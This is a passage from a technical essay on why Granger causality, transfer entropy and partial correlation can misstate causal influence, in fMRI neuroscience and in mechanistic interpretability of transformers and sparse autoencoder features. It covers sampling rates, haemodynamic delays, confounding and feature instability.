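In one of their linear models, Y is pure noise and affects X after j time steps with weight e^(−0.05j) · sin(πj/8). This weight is about 0.82 after four steps but exactly zero after 8, 16, 24 and so on. If we keep only every eighth data point, only these delays remain, and Granger causality is zero even though Y influences X at the delays in between.

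Faster sampling is only a partial solution. Zhou and colleagues found that as the sampling interval shrinks, Granger causality falls towards zero in proportion to it. This can happen if, for example, Y pushes X at a steady rate during each short interval while X also receives random jolts. Halving the interval halves the push and so quarters its variance, but only halves the variance of the jolts. The ratio of the two variances, which determines F, therefore halves. Analysts cannot compare values from recordings with different sampling rates without correcting for this.

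Slow sampling can also make an indirect influence look direct. Let node 1 be pure noise, let node 2 copy node 1 one step later with some added noise, and let node 3 copy node 2 in the same way. If we record only every second step, node 1 predicts node 3 at the next sample and node 2 predicts nothing. We would miss both true connections and infer a false one, even if we conditioned on node 2. fMRI is especially prone to such errors because its images are seconds apart. The delay between neural activity and blood flow also varies.

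A transformer computes in discrete steps, so this source of error is largely avoidable. Zhou and colleagues note that a system with a natural time step gives reliable values when sampled at that step, and an interpretability researcher can do this by recording every layer. The problem can return if they record only some layers, for example because SAEs are available only for those. An influence that passes through an unrecorded layer will then look direct.

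### Layers in place of time

Deng and colleagues used the order of the layers to set the direction of their arrows. A Granger-style analysis can use the same order in place of time. The proposed observational Causal Structure Evaluation (oCSE) does this. It comes from Mechanistic Validity's *A07 — Granger Causality / Transfer Entropy*, part of an online collection of methods for evaluating claims about a model's mechanisms.

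For a component X and a component Y in a later layer, oCSE estimates

T(X→Y) = I( Y ; X | Pa(Y) \ X ),

where Pa(Y) is the set of all components that could influence Y, and "\ X" means that X is left out. The program repeats the estimate on many random subsamples of the data and keeps an edge only if it appears in more than a chosen fraction of them. This step is called *stability selection*. The resulting graph is a candidate circuit.

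Conditioning on the other possible parents is essential. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014), which describes an older method with a similar name, calculates exact values for tree-shaped networks. In these networks, transfer entropy without suitable conditioning indicates many links that don't exist, while suitable conditioning leaves only the true ones.

Replacing time steps with layers changes the statistics. A time-series analysis assumes that the same rule operates at every moment, so it can treat successive moments as repeated observations. Each transformer layer has its own weights, so the repeated observations have to come from different prompts or tokens. Y also has no past of its own in the usual sense, because an attention head computes its output only once at each token position. The other components in Pa(Y) take the place of that past.

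This makes the set of predictors large. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, so a head in the last layer has 132 earlier heads as possible parents, not counting MLPs. Mechanistic Validity's example command uses 40 prompts. With one measurement per prompt, a linear regression on 40 or more predictors will generally fit the data perfectly, leaving no error variance to compare. A usable estimate would need more data, fewer predictors or strong assumptions.

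Mechanistic Validity offers oCSE as a way to find candidate edges to test by intervention. Testing every pair of n components this way takes on the order of n² experiments, while a single set of recordings can supply estimates for all the pairs. But Mechanistic Validity states that observational methods cannot separate causation from confounding by unobserved variables, so researchers must check the edges by intervention. If transfer entropy is high but intervening has no effect, they should treat the edge as confounded. Stability selection doesn't remove confounding, since a common cause produces the same dependence in every subsample.

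The suggested test compares the oCSE graph with a circuit found by intervention, using the *structural Hamming distance*, which counts the edges on which two graphs differ. Mechanistic Validity provides a program and a guide to interpreting the results but reports no scores, so there is no evidence yet of how well oCSE recovers a known circuit. The guide also gives little attention to the opposite failure, in which an intervention has a large effect but transfer entropy is close to zero. This may be the more serious problem in a neural network.

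### Strong effects with almost no transfer entropy

Let A, B and C be components in three successive layers, with

B = A + e and C = B + n,

where A, e and n are independent and Gaussian. B acts on C, and raising B by 1 always raises C by 1. To estimate the influence of B on C, regress C on A alone, which leaves an error variance of var(e) + var(n). Adding B reduces the error variance to var(n). Granger causality is the log of the ratio, and the conditional mutual information is half of that:

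I(C;B|A) = ½ ln( 1 + var(e)/var(n) ).

| var(e) / var(n) | I(C;B\|A), in nats | Change in C when B rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.31 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |

The information B adds about C once A is known depends on how much B varies independently of A. When this independent variation, e, is small, B adds almost nothing, even though A affects C only through B.

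This also affects how much data a researcher needs. The usual test multiplies F by the number of observations and compares the result with a threshold of 3.84. With equal variances, 40 prompts would typically give a value around 28, which is easily significant. When var(e) is a hundredth of var(n), the edge adds only about 0.4 to the statistic with 40 prompts, and a researcher would need almost 400 for it to add 3.84. Stability selection would probably discard the edge because it would rarely appear in the subsamples.

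The complaint about the receiver also applies here. If we multiply C by 10, the effect of raising B becomes 10, but the information stays the same.

Neuroscientists had this argument before anyone applied Granger causality to transformers. In 2011 Hu and colleagues described two series, X₁ and X₂, in which X₂ influences X₁ but X₁'s past completely determines X₂. Granger causality from X₂ to X₁ is then zero, which they considered a defect. Barrett and Barnett replied that zero is the right answer because X₂ is redundant and has no *independent* influence. Zero is right for a measure of independent predictive information, but setting X₂ directly breaks its dependence on X₁'s past and may change X₁ a great deal.

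Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive the size of the gap for linear systems. They define the response to a source as the variance it contributes to the receiver's next step, divided by the variance of the receiver's noise. For two series, and using only one past time step, they show that

Granger causality = response × (1 − ρ²),

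where ρ is the correlation between source and receiver, and Granger causality is the relative increase in prediction error instead of its logarithm. At a correlation of 0.9, the measure retains 19% of the response. At 0.99 it retains 2%. Dividing by 1 − ρ² would recover the response in principle, but it also magnifies errors in the estimated correlation, by a factor of about 50 when ρ is 0.99.

With more than two series, the loss depends on how well all the other predictors together account for the source, so conditioning on more variables can only increase it. Cattafesta and colleagues fitted a linear model to resting fMRI scans from ten people, with 80 brain regions grouped into eight networks. On average, Granger causality between networks was 39.4% below the response when they conditioned only on the receiving network, and 73.0% below it when they conditioned on all the other regions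 as well. Both quantities come from the same fitted model and nobody stimulated the regions, so the figures show how much the choice of measure matters but not how accurate either measure is.

Leaving out other components lets confounders create false edges, but including them suppresses true ones. In brains, the suppression is usually partial because each region has its own fluctuations that the other recordings do not predict. A language model has almost no such fluctuations because a component's inputs determine its output up to rounding.

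In a transformer, then, e is whatever B reads apart from A, and n is whatever C reads apart from B. Neither is noise in the ordinary sense, because both vary only when the researcher leaves those other inputs out of the conditioning set. Adding components to the set shrinks both terms, and the estimate rises or falls depending on which shrinks faster. The measured strength of an edge therefore depends partly on which other components the researcher chose to record.

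The result is worse with a complete conditioning set. The components that feed X also write to the residual stream, so a later component Y can usually read them too, which puts them in Pa(Y). Once we condition on everything that X reads, X has no remaining uncertainty. The conditional information between X and Y is then exactly zero, however strongly X acts on Y. An ideal version of oCSE, with unlimited data and every component recorded, would therefore delete almost every true edge between layers.

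Removing the noise from C does not solve the problem. If var(n) goes to zero while var(e) stays fixed, the information grows without limit, because e can then be recovered exactly from C. If e and n shrink together with equal variances, the information stays at 0.35 nats. If var(e) shrinks faster, it goes to zero. When both variances are exactly zero, A, B and C are equal, and B adds no information beyond A. The effect of setting B is 1 in all these cases. A program that estimates the ratio from activations close to this limit may divide one rounding error by another.

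Nonlinear components complicate matters further. Let A be Gaussian with variance 1, let B equal A when A is positive and zero otherwise, and let C = B + n. A determines B completely, so I(C;B|A) is zero. But a linear regression of C on A cannot reproduce the bend in B, which leaves an extra error variance of about 0.09. Adding B to the regression removes this error. If n also has variance 0.09, Granger causality is about 0.69, the same value as for a clear influence with equal noise. This value reflects the bend rather than the action of B on C, because the recordings and the regression would be identical if C did not use B and instead computed the same bent function directly from A.

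A researcher could restore the missing variation by adding independent random noise to B while the model runs. This would make var(e) large enough to test whether C depends on B. But adding noise to B is an intervention, and anyone who can do that can also set B to a chosen value and measure the change in C directly.

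## When the recorded quantity is not the one that acts

In fMRI, the recorded quantity is not the one that acts on other components, though most of the examples so far have assumed that the two are the same. Neurons act on one another, but the scanner measures the blood that arrives afterwards. Blood arrives sooner in some regions than in others, so a region that acts second can seem to act first. Language models don't have this delay, because researchers can read their activations exactly. But many interpretability researchers map connections between SAE features, which are also estimates.

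### The haemodynamic response

The *haemodynamic response function* (HRF) is the fMRI signal that a single brief burst of neural activity would produce. Rangaprakash, Barry and Deshpande (2023), in *The confound of hemodynamic response function variability*, estimated it from resting scans of 47 healthy adults. It peaked after about 5.7 seconds on average. The time to peak differed by an average of 13.5% (roughly three quarters of a second) between two regions of the same brain, and by 28.5% between two people.

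Signals between neurons are much faster than the hemodynamic response. Barnett and Seth, in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes*, give typical synaptic delays as 10 to 50 milliseconds. If region A excites region B with a 50-millisecond delay, but A's hemodynamic response peaks after 6 seconds and B's after 5, the scanner will show B peaking almost a second before A.

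Such differences exist even within a single visual area. In *Resting-state fMRI signals contain spectral signatures of local hemodynamic response timing*, Bailes, Gomez and colleagues (2023) showed people a flickering checkerboard whose contrast rose and fell every 20 seconds. Some voxels in the primary visual cortex consistently responded later than others. Bailes and colleagues point out that a region may show an early response because its neurons responded quickly or only because its blood supply did.

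The direction of blood flow may also be mistaken for the direction of neural influence. In *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy*, Webb, Ferguson and colleagues (2013) computed Granger causality from scans of people performing seven tasks. The apparent sources lay where the main arteries supply the brain, and the apparent targets lay near the large veins that drain it.

Researchers even dispute whether the fMRI signal always changes in the same direction as neural activity. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, reported many voxels where the signal and the estimated use of oxygen moved in opposite directions. A reanalysis of their data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, attributes most of these cases to noise in the oxygen estimates. Inverting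 one of two signals would not affect linear Granger causality, which does not depend on how each signal is scaled, but it would reverse the sign of their correlation, and an analyst might mistake excitation for inhibition.

### Deconvolution

*Deconvolution* tries to recover the neural activity from the recorded signal. If s is the activity and h the HRF, the recording m is the convolution of h with s, plus noise. In terms of frequencies, this is a multiplication, M = H·S + noise. Dividing M by H would recover S if there were no noise, but H is close to zero at high frequencies, where the division would magnify any noise enormously. A common remedy is

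S ≈ H\*M / (|H|² + ε₀²),

where H\* is the complex conjugate of H and ε₀² is the power of the noise. This is nearly the same as dividing by H where the response is strong, and it shrinks the estimate towards zero where noise dominates.

The formula requires the HRF, h, which nobody can measure directly in a person at rest. One popular method treats peaks in the signal as responses to brief neural events and finds the HRF that best fits the signal around them. When Rangaprakash's group repeated its HRF estimates after four weeks, agreement was moderate (0.51, where 1 is perfect). Deconvolution changed the measured differences in functional connectivity between women and men by a median of 15.4%. Rangaprakash and colleagues describe this change as the error from ignoring the HRF, but that assumes the deconvolved result is right.

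### A test in epileptic rats

David, Guillemain and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI*, tested these methods on a strain of rats with absence epilepsy. The rats' seizures last about 20 seconds and recur about once a minute when the animals are at rest. Earlier electrode recordings had traced the seizures to the part of the somatosensory cortex that handles touch around the mouth, so the team had good reason to believe that this region drove the network.

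They scanned six rats while recording EEG, and analysed three regions: this part of the cortex, the thalamus and the striatum. An injected contrast agent made the scanner sensitive to blood volume instead of blood oxygen, but the timing problem is the same. The cortex, thought to act first, had an abnormally slow response. According to the fitted models, its HRF was 21 seconds wide at half its height, compared with 7 seconds in the thalamus and 8.5 in the striatum.

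For each pair of regions, David and colleagues subtracted Granger causality in one direction from Granger causality in the other. They computed p-values by comparing each difference with those from 999 data sets in which they had shifted the regions' signals by random amounts. They then deconvolved the signals with an HRF fitted to each region and repeated the analysis. Their reference came from electrode recordings of the same three regions in five other rats. For these recordings, they used a different measure of direction, based on how well the state of one signal determines the state of another.

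| Pair | Granger causality, raw fMRI | Granger causality, deconvolved | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortex and striatum | Striatum leads by 0.047 (p < 0.001) | Cortex leads by 0.017 (p = 0.038) | Cortex leads (p < 10⁻⁹) |
| Cortex and thalamus | No direction: 0.000 (p < 0.471) | Cortex leads by 0.032 (p = 0.002) | Cortex leads (p < 0.002) |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum leads by 0.011 (p = 0.023) | Striatum leads by 0.010 (p = 0.046) | No direction (p > 0.39) |

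The striatum appeared to drive the network in the raw signals, but the cortex did after deconvolution. The most worrying result is that the largest difference in the study, 0.047, was highly significant but in the wrong direction. A small p-value only shows that the asymmetry in the recordings is unlikely to be chance, and slow blood vessels can cause a real asymmetry.

After a Bonferroni correction for testing three pairs, only the arrow from cortex to thalamus would remain significant. The deconvolved signals also gave an arrow from striatum to thalamus that the electrode recordings did not support.

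David and colleagues also used dynamic causal modelling, which estimates the HRFs and the connections together. They compared 15 models, five for each possible driver. Pooling the evidence within each set of five favoured the cortex in all six rats, but in rats 3 and 5 the best single model had the striatum as the driver. In rat 5 that model's advantage was below the factor of about 20 usually taken as strong evidence, and in rat 3 it disappeared when they averaged over models with the same driver. They had also made the problem much easier by taking the timing of the seizures from the EEG and giving every model one driver and only one-way connections, leaving little more to infer from the data than where the seizures entered.

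The electrode reference also has limits. The electrode rats moved freely, while the scanned rats were paralysed and on a ventilator, and no animal provided both kinds of data. The electrode analysis was also observational. On average, each spike of a seizure peaked in the cortex 5.5 milliseconds before the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before the striatum, but in one of the five rats the thalamus led the cortex by 2.2 milliseconds. An unrecorded source could produce such an order by reaching the cortex first. The best evidence that the cortex drives the seizures comes from a then-unpublished intervention that David and colleagues mention in passing, in which injecting a drug that silences this part of the cortex stopped the discharges.

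They also chose the three regions partly because blood responses differed among them, and the cortical response was pathological. The experiment therefore shows that differences in blood flow can reverse the inferred direction of influence, but not how often this happens in healthy brains.

### What filtering preserves and slow sampling destroys

David and colleagues blamed the differences between HRFs. Seth, Chorley and Barnett (2013) replied with theory and simulations, including detailed models of spiking neurons. They found that Granger causality is robust to a wide range of changes in the HRF, even in its time to peak. It can fail when these changes are combined with severe downsampling or heavy measurement noise, which they say are typical of fMRI.

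This is surprising, since a later peak looks like exactly the kind of thing that should confuse a method based on time order. To see why it need not, return to the pair in which Y is pure noise and Xₜ equals Yₜ₋₁ plus independent noise, all with variance 1. Granger causality is ln 2 from Y to X and zero in the other direction. Now suppose that we record X exactly, but that slow blood vessels turn Y into

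yₜ = 1.8yₜ₋₁ − 0.81yₜ₋₂ + Yₜ.

A burst in Y now produces a recorded response that peaks eight or nine steps later, long after X has reacted. But we can still work out the original activity by rearranging the equation:

Yₜ = yₜ − 1.8yₜ₋₁ + 0.81yₜ₋₂.

The past of y contains the same information as the past of Y, so Granger causality is still ln 2 in the true direction and zero in the other. The response peaks late, but this doesn't matter because it starts at once.

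A pure delay, by contrast, completely reverses the inferred direction of influence. If we record Y three steps late, with no smearing, each burst appears in X before it appears in y. Granger causality is then zero from y to X and ln 2 from X to y.

Engineers call a filter *minimum-phase* if it is stable and we can undo it, as in the first case, using only present and past values. In *Minimum-phase property of the hemodynamic response function*, Novelli, Barnett and colleagues (2023) examined a standard HRF curve and simplified, linear versions of two biophysical models, and found that all three are minimum-phase for a wide range of plausible settings. The exceptions are settings that make the signal dip briefly before it rises, and researchers still disagree about whether real brains show this dip. In one of the models, the dip appears only if a ratio describing where the signal comes from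 exceeds 1.27, and the default in the most common software is 1. Granger's defenders therefore have a good but incomplete case on this point.

Noise and slow sampling do much more damage. In the example, y has a variance of about 264. If we add measurement noise with 1% of that variance, the rearranged equation gives an estimate of Y with noise about 13 times as large as Y. A better estimator would reduce this noise but could not recover Y fully.

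Suppose we now remove the noise and keep only every tenth value of each series. The rearranged equation no longer works, because it requires neighbouring values of y. The last available value of y predates the burst that is about to appear in X, so Granger causality from y to X is exactly zero. Granger causality from X to y becomes slightly positive, because X clearly shows a burst that is still passing through y. With enough data, a test would detect influence only from X to y, which is the wrong direction.

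Knowing the HRF does not solve this problem. *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* describes a method that, given each region's true HRF, was unaffected by regional differences in simulations but could still infer the reverse direction from downsampled data. Most scanners take an image every 0.5 to 3 seconds, and David and colleagues took one every 3 seconds. Their result is therefore compatible with Seth and colleagues' theory, in which a slow HRF is harmless only when sampling is fast and noise is low.

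Faster scanning helps. Lin, Ahveninen and colleagues (2014), in *Increasing fMRI Sampling Rate Improves Granger Causality Estimates*, took an image every 100 milliseconds while volunteers responded to something they saw, and Granger causality detected the expected direction of influence. It may also be defensible to use Granger causality more modestly, to compare the same connection under two conditions. In simulations, Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013), in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?*, found that Granger causality between fMRI signals rises with Granger causality between the underlying neural signals. The comparison might therefore show which condition has the higher neural value, as long as the HRF is the same in both.

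### SAE features as measurements

An SAE approximates an activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each f is a feature's activation, each d is its direction and b is a constant. The features are fixed functions of x, so they involve no delay and no random noise. But later layers read x, not the features. An edge between two features is therefore a statement about the model expressed in units that a separate network chose, and it can be wrong because of the units.

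Which features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns depends partly on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations and changed only the random seed that sets the starting weights. For an MLP in Llama 3 8B, SAEs with 131,000 features shared only 30% of them. The overlap was higher for an older type of SAE, which penalizes large activations, than for the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. An appendix to *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had described SAE training as robust across two seeds. These findings need not conflict, because different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well.

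Training an SAE with a different seed can remove an edge from the map. Suppose a layer contains two independent quantities, a and b, with equal variance, and a later component C copies a. One SAE might learn a and b as its features. The correlation with C is then 1 for a and 0 for b, so the map has one edge. With another seed, the SAE might learn (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, which are the same axes rotated within their plane. (Real SAE features are usually non-negative, but that doesn't matter here.) Each has a correlation of 0.71 with C. At the 0.9 cut-off that Deng and colleagues used, the edge disappears, although the model is the same. A cut-off below 0.71 would give two edges. Brain researchers have a similar problem when they draw regions in the wrong places and so mix signals, which was very damaging in the NetSim simulations.

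Intervening on the features does not show which map is right. Changing either rotated feature changes C, because each one contains some of a. Both maps are correct about their own features, and neither set is the unique set the model uses.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this rotation in SAEs. For each feature, they estimated the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text. In artificial data with known features, SAEs could recover the right subspace, such as the plane in the example, but divide it into different features with each seed.

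This is fairly good news for maps of important features, since the stable ones have most of the influence. For the rest, it suggests measuring influence between subspaces. In the example, either pair of features together predicts C perfectly. But someone who trains a single SAE cannot tell from its map which edges would appear again with another seed.

SAEs can also *split* one concept among several features. Bhalla and colleagues, for example, found the days of the week spread over many. Suppose a concept is present on 10% of tokens and always switches C on. If the SAE divides it evenly between two features that are never active together, each feature's correlation with C is only 0.69, so a cut-off of 0.9 excludes both edges. Ablating either feature would show an effect, but only on half of the relevant tokens.

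Merging can create a false path. Suppose P drives A, and B drives C, with no link between the two pairs. If the SAE represents A and B with one feature M, the map will show P → M → C. Each edge reflects a real influence, but P has no effect on C. Testing the edges separately would not expose the mistake, but changing P and measuring C would.

### What the features leave out

The difference between x and its approximation is the *reconstruction error*. Researchers usually report it as a share of variance, which can be a poor guide to its effect on later components. Suppose x has two parts, s with variance 100 and t with variance 0.3, and the SAE captures s perfectly and ignores t. The SAE explains 99.7% of the variance, but if a later component depends only on t, none of that component's input appears on the map. If s and t also tend to respond to the same words, s will correlate with the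 component, and the map will show an edge between them even though s has no effect on it.

Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, measured how much a small set of features can leave out, using GPT-2 small. The model was given prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which it should complete with "Mary". The sparse autoencoder (SAE) explained 99.7% of the variance in the activations, probably partly because all the prompts followed one template. The fifteen features that responded most selectively to particular names explained only 31%. With all fifteen ablated, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts, so it must have been able to get the name from something else in the activation vector. A map of just these fifteen features would omit most of what later layers can read.

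The more selective features also tended to have weaker effects when ablated, with a correlation of −0.56. Changes such as rewording the prompts substantially weakened the features' effects on the output, even where they did not do the same to the features' pattern of activity. Munigety tested one task in one small model, so these numbers may not be typical, but they show how a map built from activity could look the same on new text after the influence it should represent had weakened.

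Ablation can reveal that this edge is false if the researcher subtracts the feature for s from the original vector, which leaves t and the later component unchanged. Replacing the vector with an edited reconstruction, as Deng and colleagues did, removes t too. The later component then changes no matter which feature the researcher meant to ablate, so the false edge appears to pass the test.

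## Common causes and unrecorded influences

In the last example, the map contained a false edge because the SAE left out t, the quantity that drove the later component. Neuroscientists have this problem on a much larger scale, since their recordings miss almost everything that drives the neurons they study. The usual statistical remedy is to condition on other variables, which works only if the recording includes the right ones.

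### What conditioning does to a correlation

Let Z be a neuron that feeds two others:

X = Z + e₁ and Y = Z + e₂,

where Z, e₁ and e₂ are independent and have variance 1. X and Y each have variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so they have a correlation of 0.5 although neither acts on the other. Their *partial correlation* given Z is the correlation that remains after we subtract from each whatever Z predicts linearly. Only e₁ and e₂ are left, so it is 0 and the false edge disappears.

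Now suppose we have only a noisy copy of Z, W = Z + e₃, where e₃ also has variance 1. The best prediction of Z from W leaves half of Z's variance unexplained, and X and Y still share this half. Their remaining covariance is 1/2 and their remaining variances are 3/2, so the partial correlation is 1/3. If the copy's noise has variance v, the partial correlation is v/(1 + 2v). To bring it below 0.05, the noise variance would have to be less than about 6% of Z's variance. More data would not reduce this false correlation. With 10,000 observations the standard error is about 0.01, so even a false partial correlation of 0.05 would be highly significant.

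With more variables, we can compute partial correlations from the inverse of the covariance matrix. Biswas and Shlizerman (2021), in *Statistical Perspective on Functional and Causal Neural Connectomics*, give the formula −γᵢⱼ/√(γᵢᵢγⱼⱼ), where the γs are entries of the inverse. For X, Y and W, all three partial correlations are 1/3, so the map would show an edge between every pair, even though none of the three variables affects another. Partial correlation fixes ordinary correlation's sensitivity to third parties, as Biswas and Shlizerman write, but only when the recording captures those third parties accurately.

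In a chain, conditioning on the middle variable removes a real but indirect influence. Let M = X + e₁ and Y = M + e₂, where X now has variance 1. The correlation between X and Y is 0.58, but their partial correlation given M is 0. Zero is correct for a map of direct connections, but raising X by 1 would still raise Y by 1. As with Ising couplings, the partial correlation would also be 0 if M drove both X and Y.

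Conditioning can also create a dependence. Suppose A, B and e are independent with unit variance, and C = A + B + e. Then A and B have a correlation of 0, but a partial correlation of −0.5 given C. Statisticians call C a *collider*. Conditioning on a collider also produced the false Ising coupling between two coin flips. An analyst who conditions on every recorded neuron will probably include some colliders.

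Real networks contain direct connections, indirect paths and shared inputs all at once. Pernice, Staude and colleagues (2011), in *How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks*, show how their effects add up in a linear model of spiking neurons. The covariance of two neurons is a sum over all pairs of paths that lead to them from the same source. A direct connection counts as one of these pairs, with one of the two neurons as the source. Suppose that every connection has a weight of 0.1 and every neuron fires at the same rate. A direct connection would then contribute 0.1 to the covariance and each shared input 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so a hundred shared inputs would contribute ten times as much as the direct connection.

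### Mehler and Kording's argument

Mehler and Kording argue that recording a small share of a brain leaves confounding unresolved, however sophisticated the statistics. They use the *back-door criterion* from causal inference. To learn A's effect on B from recordings, we need to record a set of variables that blocks every path by which something else could influence both and contains nothing that A affects. For typical questions about the brain, they say, the set would include millions of neurons. An experimenter who records a few hundred has little reason to think these are the important ones.

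Unrecorded influences can reverse the sign of an observed relationship, an effect known as Simpson's paradox. Suppose B = A/2 + U, where U is unrecorded. While an animal is attentive, A averages 10 and U averages 0, so B averages 5. While it is inattentive, A averages 2 and U averages 10, so B averages 11. Across the whole recording, B is lower when A is higher, although raising A would raise B in either state.

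Many different wirings can fit the same data. Suppose that N neurons influence one another linearly from one time step to the next, so that an N × N matrix describes their wiring, and that we record K signals. Correlating every signal with every signal one step earlier gives K² numbers, which leaves N² − K² dimensions of the wiring undetermined. If we record 100 of 1,000 neurons, 990,000 of the million dimensions remain undetermined. If we record 500, 750,000 remain. Scanning more people does not change this. But the count covers only one time lag, so it does not prove that inference must always fail. Other lags would add constraints, as would knowing that most connections are absent.

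Simulations suggest that leaving even a small share of neurons unrecorded can make the reconstructed network less accurate. In one study that Mehler and Kording cite, leaving out 20% of the neurons reduced the quality of the reconstruction from 100% to 70%, where chance was 50%. They allow exceptions when recordings are fast and connections are sparse, because a signal may then have time to travel from one neuron to another only by the direct route.

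Mehler and Kording think that the field's vocabulary hides the problem. Terms such as "Granger causality", "information flow" and "effective connectivity" suggest mechanisms, and researchers write that one region "drives" another when they have only measured a statistical relationship. One of their examples is a 2008 paper that Kording co-wrote, which said that these methods had revealed a great deal about interactions between brain structures. They now write that it could simply have said that other neurons' activity is a good predictor. They propose calling most of what the field measures "interregional signal correlations".

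Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make a related complaint about AI interpretability. Of the ten papers they examined, none had a section setting out the assumptions behind its causal claims, although six discussed them in part. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such section, but it is weak evidence because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. The complaint is milder than Mehler and Kording's, since most of the ten papers did use interventions. Lin and Liu want researchers to explain why an intervention's effect is evidence for the proposed mechanism rather than another.

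### Modelling the neurons that nobody recorded

Researchers who cannot record the missing neurons can try to include them in a statistical model. The standard models explain a neuron's activity by its *coupling* to other recorded neurons and its *tuning* to the stimulus. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* (Sachdeva, Bak and colleagues, 2026) adds unrecorded factors that several neurons share.

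A small example shows what goes wrong when we leave out the unrecorded factor. Let s be the stimulus, z an unrecorded input, and n and y two recorded neurons:

n = s + z + e₁ and y = s + z + e₂,

where every term on the right is independent with variance 1. Neither neuron acts on the other. But if we regress y on n and s, each gets a weight of 1/2, when the true weights are 0 and 1. The regression uses n because n carries information about z, and it reduces the weight on s to compensate.

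Adding z to the model does not solve the problem, because many combinations of weights then fit the recordings equally well. If we hold the equation for n fixed, all three rows below predict exactly the same data:

| Weight on n (coupling) | Weight on s (tuning) | Weight on z | Variance of y's own noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1.375 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1.5 |

Sachdeva and colleagues fitted their model from 30 random starting points. The estimates barely varied, even though the model has a family of equivalent solutions, but coupling was consistently too high and tuning too low. When they spread the starting points along that family, the fits still gathered near the solution in which the neuron's own noise was largest. In the example, this is the last row, the same wrong answer that the regression gave without z.

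Sachdeva and colleagues have no theoretical explanation for why the algorithm reaches that solution. But the result matters in practice because researchers often rerun a fit to check that the answer is stable, and every run can give the same wrong answer.

Their remedy is to work out which coupling and tuning weights are exactly zero before estimating the others. In the example, knowing that the coupling is zero rules out every row but the first. They prove that this makes the remaining weights identifiable if there are at least as many zeros as unrecorded factors and a further condition on the weights holds. In simulations, the errors almost vanished when they gave the program the true zeros, and were much smaller than usual when the program inferred the zeros from data. Penalizing non-zero weights during the fit, a common shortcut, did not work. The remedy therefore depends on finding the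 zeros, which shared inputs can also make difficult.

Predicting each time step from the one before did not remove the problem. In this version of the model, ordinary regression gave correct answers only if the unrecorded factor was independent from one step to the next. If the factor changed slowly, the estimated coupling was again too high. Inferring the zeros corrected the tuning estimates but not the coupling estimates.

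Sachdeva and colleagues then fitted models with and without unrecorded factors to four real recordings. In one from monkey visual cortex and one from rat auditory cortex, including the factors raised tuning relative to coupling, as they expected, but the couplings also grew, which they had not expected from the simulations. In a second monkey recording, coupling fell noticeably and tuning hardly changed. In rat hippocampus, almost nothing changed. Nobody knows the true wiring in these animals, so the results show that the estimates can depend heavily on the model, but not that the new estimates are right.

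The unrecorded factors explained little of the activity in most of these data sets, and Sachdeva and colleagues conclude that coupling estimates should improve as recordings grow. They are much more optimistic than Mehler and Kording, but their conclusion depends on the assumption that unrecorded influences consist of a few factors shared by many neurons. An unrecorded neuron that sends input to only two of the recorded neurons would not fit this assumption, but it would still make those two correlate.

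### The prompt as a common driver

A complete recording can still contain many common causes. Researchers can record every unit in a language model, which seems to avoid the problem of unrecorded influences, but the prompt is a common cause of all the model's activations. Mehler and Kording suggest testing connectivity methods on systems that researchers can record completely, including engineered ones such as microprocessors.

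A contract, for example, may activate features for legal vocabulary, formal tone and long sentences. These features will correlate across a mixed collection of texts, whether or not any of them affects another. The researcher has the prompt, but conditioning on it would leave no variation to analyse, because the same prompt always produces the same activations. Conditioning on a label such as "legal text" does leave variation, but the label, like the noisy copy W, only roughly summarises what the model read, and two features may still respond to the same differences between contracts. In models that send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, the choice of expert is another common cause.

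The same problem affects probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, points out that a probe for a word's part of speech may really be detecting how common the word is, since the two are correlated. Later layers may also never use the property the probe detects.

Most analyses also leave out much of what they could record, keeping only some features, layers or tokens. Lin and Liu cite an experiment by Leask and colleagues in which about a third of the features in a larger SAE were missing from a smaller one trained on the same data. A missing feature may well influence two that the analysis includes. Munigety found something similar when ablating individual name features in GPT-2. Each ablation weakened the model's preference for the corresponding name, by 0.67 logits on average, and Munigety attributes the model's ability to do without all fifteen features to redundant pathways.

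Analyzing only some token positions can hide a common cause, because attention moves information between positions. At the end of "The Colosseum is in", a feature for Italy and a feature for capital cities may both depend on activations at the word "Colosseum". An analysis of the final token alone would include both features but not the activations they both depend on.

### Two features that one layer writes together

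Suppose an MLP in layer 3 detects a legal context with strength c, and adds c to the residual stream along each of two perpendicular directions, d₁ and d₂. Feature A is the amount along d₁ after layer 3, and feature B is the amount along d₂ after layer 4. Layer 4 writes nothing in either direction. A and B both equal c on every prompt, so their correlation is 1, and a map like Deng and colleagues' would include an arrow from A to B. But if we ablate A after layer 3, the vector changes from c·d₁ + c·d₂ to c·d₂, and B is still c.

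Conditioning cannot show that the arrow between A and B is false. If the recording omits c, the correlation between A and B stays at 1. If it includes c, A and B have no variation left once we know c, so their partial correlation is undefined (zero divided by zero). Adding prompts does not help, because the MLP always writes the two features together.

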